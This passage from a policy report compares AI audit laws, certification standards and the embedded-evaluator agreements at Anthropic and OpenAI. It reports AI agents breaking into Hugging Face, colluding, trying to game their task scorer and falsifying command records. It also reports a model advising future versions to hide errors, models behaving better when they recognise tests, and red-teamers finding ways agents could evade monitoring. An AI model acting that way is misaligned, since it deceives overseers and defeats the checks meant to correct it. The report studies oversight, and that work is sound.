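| Illinois | Developer's own framework | Developer | Necessary materials | Redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California | None for developers yet | Developer, if it wants an audit | No guarantee | No audit report required | Verifier may lose its designation |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer's own framework | Developer | Materials, staff and systems | Redacted report | Up to $1 million a day |
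| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Developer, from a licensed group | Materials, staff and systems | Redacted report | Corrective plan; emergency order if danger is imminent |
| New York bill | Developer's own framework | Developer, from an approved group after 2028 | Necessary materials | Verifier's summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code | Developer's own risk criteria, which it must justify | Developer | Enough to test the model properly | At most a summary | Fines under the AI Act |

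### When the EU requires an outside examiner

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Their makers must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, and the systems must then pass a conformity assessment. For most of these uses, the maker does the assessment itself, without an outside auditor, then signs a declaration and puts the European safety mark on the product.

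The Act requires an outside examiner in two main situations. The first is for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The maker can assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards for the Act's requirements. If those standards don't exist yet, or the maker hasn't fully followed them, it needs a notified body, the same kind of certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. The second is for AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, where the examiner considers the AI as part of that approval.

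The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Vietnam's law seems stricter as written. According to Cooley, it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

Self-assessment may be reasonable if penalties can deal with faults later. But rejected job applicants rarely learn that software was the reason, so the threat of a penalty may be weak.

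### What an ISO certificate for AI covers

Companies can also get a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard like those for quality and safety. A certified organisation has an AI policy, gives people responsibility for carrying it out, assesses risks and effects on the public, and regularly reviews whether these measures work. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk to accept.

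A certificate for a developer's management system doesn't certify any model as safe or prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. For example, a developer's procedure might require a senior manager to review test results before every release. If the manager reads some alarming results, records her reasons and approves the release anyway, an auditor may find that the management system worked as designed.

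A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers, in addition to the general impartiality rules for all certifiers of management systems. Audit teams must understand AI technology and its particular risks, including bias, and certifiers must allow enough time for the complexity of the client's work. These rules should make audits more competent, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

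An AI certificate could still be useful, as the workplace safety certificate OHSAS 18001 seems to have been, but a developer can't use yearly counts of catastrophes to check whether its safety system works.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of certain AI software that employers use to choose between job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The employer or vendor can pay for the audit, but the auditor can't have a financial interest in either of them or have helped to build or use the software.

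The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the software selects, and divides it by the share for the group it selects most often. For example:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish its 0.70 and keep using the software. Publishing the ratio might embarrass the employer into finding a better tool, or give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit under other laws, but both possibilities also give the employer a reason not to publish.

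In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, or just under 5%, and the required notices from 13.

The researchers couldn't conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't see how recruiters use the score, so an employer with no audit on its website might have broken the law, used exempt software or used none. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

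The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and applicants have little way of knowing when they have grounds to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

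The comptroller's review checked the enforcer's work. The word "potential" matters because the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about which software the law covered. Even so, the difference between one and 17 is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

The Illinois law avoids the worst of this problem. It applies to developers above fixed levels of revenue and computing, regardless of how they describe their products. They must also register with a state agency, which will publish a list of registered developers. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the audit reports to see which reports are missing.

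Supporters of AI audits disagree about how much legal force helps. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor registry, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Local Law 144 is consistent with his concern, but its requirement and enforcement were weak, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a strong requirement.

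### Which remedies the laws adopt

The table compares the American measures for frontier developers with the remedies described earlier for auditors' incentives. The FRONTIER Act column covers the Act's licensed verifiers.

| Remedy | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | No | No | No |
| Payment from a pool, levy or insurer | No | No | No | No |
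| Fee can't depend on the result | Yes | Yes, for designated verifiers | Left to regulations | Yes |
| Publication of verdicts | Redacted report | No | Redacted report | Summary |
| Back-checks | No | No | If officials order one | No |
| Rotation | No | No | No | No |
| Government can remove an auditor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2029 |
| Liability for bad audits | No new liability | No new liability | Mostly removes it | No new liability |

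All four let the developer choose its auditor, although the choice of auditor was central to the Gujarat reform. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the arrangement to bond ratings before 2008. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

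A pool to pay for audits might not be hard to set up. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and could collect money for audits the same way. Assigning auditors would be harder, because few firms are likely to understand AI models, and some may have worked for the developer they would have to examine.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to back-checks, because officials could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. But the bill doesn't require them to use a different verifier or to pick reports at random. If five developers each received two reports a year, repeating two of the ten assessments would match the 20% rate in Gujarat. Part of the work would be easier to repeat than a pollution reading, since a second verifier could run the same tests on the same version of a model. But the second verifier's judgement about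 whether the benefits outweighed the risks would be no easier to check than the first's.

The same bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A practical argument for this protection is that no verifier could pay for a catastrophe, and some might refuse the work if they were liable, as rating agencies did when Congress made them more liable. But losing a licence would then be the main penalty for carelessness. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule is demanding, but Scholl's doubts about whether governments would shut down a verifier apply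 here too.

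## What outside assessors of AI companies can and cannot establish

Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028, but Anthropic and OpenAI already let outside researchers examine their models and, more recently, work inside their offices. The companies do this voluntarily and negotiate what the researchers may see and publish. The first reports suggest what an AI auditor could find out and how much it would have to accept without being able to check.

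### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to believe the company.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about training and management |
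| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff in several departments | That the company isn't deliberately deceiving it |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything inside every model, and any other area of concern | That no very well hidden deception has escaped it |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All systems, hardware and decision-making | Almost nothing |

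At AAL-1, an auditor could test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but would rely on the company's written statement about how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model it examined is the one customers use, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They warn that audits at either level can find mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud.

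Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor that wants to rule out deception can't rely on a company's logs unless it knows that nobody has altered them, so AAL-3 requires computing records with cryptographic proof of their origin. It also requires many specialist subcontractors and a lead auditor who stays for years, but the field is short of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund trial audits and research on these problems.

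An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. A developer may keep its public chatbot under tight control while its own staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Even if its product is secure, thieves may be able to copy the model from its servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, which is a much larger job than testing a model before release.

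### Anthropic's agreements

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worried that details of the architecture might leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. The six don't share their work with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

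Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can say whether it thinks the removals were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. If METR objected, readers would at least know that there was a dispute.

Anthropic's other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is to evaluate models and try to make them misbehave, but that partnership is at an early stage.

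Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. The comparison also leaves out that a bank can't pick its government examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

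### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
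- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find this in the records it has permission to see, or ask OpenAI to confirm it, before publishing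 it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

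According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access to AI companies' models and the credits needed to run them. METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR therefore depends on AI companies more for access than for money.

### How the terms compare with the evaluators' conditions

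In September 2026, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions that would make assessments from inside a company credible. The table compares these conditions with the two agreements that give the most detail.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
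|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | Largely: no payment and no veto | Partly: its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove evidence |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Only METR has this much access | Yes, though each has a different task |
| Methods, findings and limits on access are public | Largely: METR can dispute removals | Partly: Apollo can describe the limits, but not repeat what staff say |
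| Protection from retaliation | Own funding, but access depends on Anthropic | Access depends on OpenAI |
| Access like that of a senior employee | Nearly, except for model architecture | No: agreed models, periods and staff |

The Forum would allow exceptions to full access only for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. Even Anthropic's terms for METR don't quite meet that standard, and its terms for SecureBio are much further from it because Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes.

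Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, both organisations accepted terms from OpenAI that did not meet the Forum's condition on access. They may have decided, perhaps correctly, that a limited assessment was better than none. But their acceptance also suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power as long as companies can refuse to let them in.

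### The dispute over Altman's promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

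Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how that earlier investigation worked, but he also has a grievance because OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

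OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. One of its managers said that assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, since Apollo may not need to read every message in the company to test four claims, but it doesn't show that Apollo's access is like an employee's. Anthropic had given METR access much closer to an employee's a month earlier, so the lack of a standard can't fully explain the limits on Apollo's access.

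Restrictions on an assessor's conversations with staff may matter more than restrictions on its access to documents. An assessor knows which documents to request only if somebody tells it they exist. Staff also know which safety checks people skip when a release is late.

### What reviews of the companies' reports have found

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might contribute to a later catastrophe by sabotaging work. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, but METR still had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and its methods would not have withstood a determined attempt to mislead it.

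In May 2026, METR (2026) published a less favourable review of another Anthropic report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

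A certificate would have left out most of this information. METR agreed with the conclusion, so it might simply have given a pass, and nobody outside would have learned that the company's argument was inadequate. Readers who know the argument was weak have reason to read the next report more carefully, because the outside evidence may be less reassuring by then. Anthropic also planned to revise its report after the review.

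Assessors have also tested safeguards directly. Over three weeks in July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, looked for ways that AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could escape OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An earlier three-week test at Anthropic had also found new weaknesses.

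OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal that it had done so. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the researchers have not verified this. The exercise is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, but weaker evidence that the safeguards now work.

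### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for information about the program that scored their tasks, so that they could trick it into passing them.

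The agents also tampered with the records that an auditor would use. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent made the record show one command while running another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more careful tampering. The implant maker PIP doctored its own records, but an AI system may be able to falsify an auditor's evidence even when its developer is trying to be honest.

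OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. It agreed on seven questions with METR, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators were not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or whether the agents had attacked anyone else. They also left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They could not retrieve data directly, and they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down after the attack.

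The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and increased the total to about 1,300. METR says the extra data greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but an assessor at a less willing company would have had only the first set.

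Three people could not read so many transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

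METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the scope and terms. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls in drafting the report, though it stands by the substance. On the incentive view, even an unpaid assessor would face such pressure. The report is still highly unflattering to OpenAI's models, so the pressure evidently had a limited effect.

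### Why a certificate may be premature

A certifier needs a measurement that stays roughly the same no matter who takes it, and tests of AI models often don't provide one. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

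It isn't obvious whether to count cheating as failure when measuring the model's time horizon. Someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should, but someone worried about dangerous abilities may see successful cheating as a sign of skill. If certification required a time horizon of no more than 100 hours, this choice would decide whether the model was certified.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo of earlier models, including o3 and o4-mini. Special training reduced covert misbehaviour from about 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised the tests, and the researchers found that this recognition lowered the rate. Part of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

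Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks its work is real and 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test. The table shows the rate an assessor would measure.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in real work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 98% | 0.2% | 5% |

If a new version of a model were better only at recognising tests, it would look much safer than the old one. An honest second assessor using the same tests would get the same misleading result.

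Other tests measure the danger less directly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model could answer questions about viruses well but still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Epoch AI also found these tests the easiest to interpret, because the companies had published too little about the others. An assessor with access to the unpublished details could at least tell readers what the others measured.

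Even a sound result can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if a developer connects the model to new tools, loosens a filter or replaces one version with another. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests on early versions of its models before release, so the released version may not be the one the assessors tested.

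Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had also become too easy to show how capable its models were. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

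### Checking a claim instead of certifying a model

An assessor can find out whether a company did what it said without having a complete measure of safety. It can repeat a test and compare the results, check whether the released model is the one the company tested, or review the records of a release decision. These checks are closer to financial auditing than to certifying that a dam is safe. Brundage and colleagues include them in their definition of an audit, along with judging whether the company's practices are good enough.

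Narrow checks would have found some of the problems described above. METR did not need to know how dangerous the model was to see that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. Similarly, a researcher does not need to estimate how likely an agent is to evade a monitoring system to show that it could.

Apollo is also testing claims that something never happened, which are harder to establish. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from OpenAI's internal use and found no attempt at subversion. It could be 95% confident that fewer than one transcript in 1,000 contained an attempt, since at that rate the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if OpenAI had a million transcripts, they could still contain up to 1,000 attempts. If Apollo noticed only half of the attempts it read, the limit would double to 2,000. The result would help someone compare two models,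 but it would not prove that there were no attempts.

The company also has a lot of influence over which claims assessors test. It could invite them to verify ten true statements about its monitoring and none about the risk that worries its staff most. Customers might then hear only that independent experts had confirmed its safety claims. Publishing the questions the company declined to let assessors study would make this harder.

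### What a back-check could look like

A second assessor who repeated the first one's tests, as back-checkers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings, would catch invented or careless results but would not discover that the test itself was poor. Some back-checks should therefore use different methods.

In METR's study of the Hugging Face attack, the investigators checked their own data by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each one had been written. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also learned that their automated search for faked records, which had found 96 cases, had missed several others, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

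An outside body could test an assessor by planting faults for it to find. It might add altered transcripts to a collection, or include a model that it had trained to sabotage certain tasks. If the assessor found 16 of 20 planted faults, it would seem to catch about 80% of them, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If it had also found 40 real faults, the best estimate would be 50 real faults in total, with ten still undiscovered. The test could overstate the assessor's ability, because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if a model is trying to hide them. The developer shouldn't plant the faults itself, since it could choose easy ones or tell the assessor where to look.

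Two teams that search the same material separately can estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five.

This estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same things. If a second team had also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts, both teams might have overlooked the same behaviour, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. The second team should use more human readers and, where it can, another company's model.

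A second team also needs access to the model. OpenAI says that after the attack it deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that even its own researchers could no longer use it. That was probably a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped break into another company, but it meant METR could not test how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. To make back-checks possible, an agreement would have to require the developer to keep a secure copy of any model it gives to assessors and let a second team run it under supervision.
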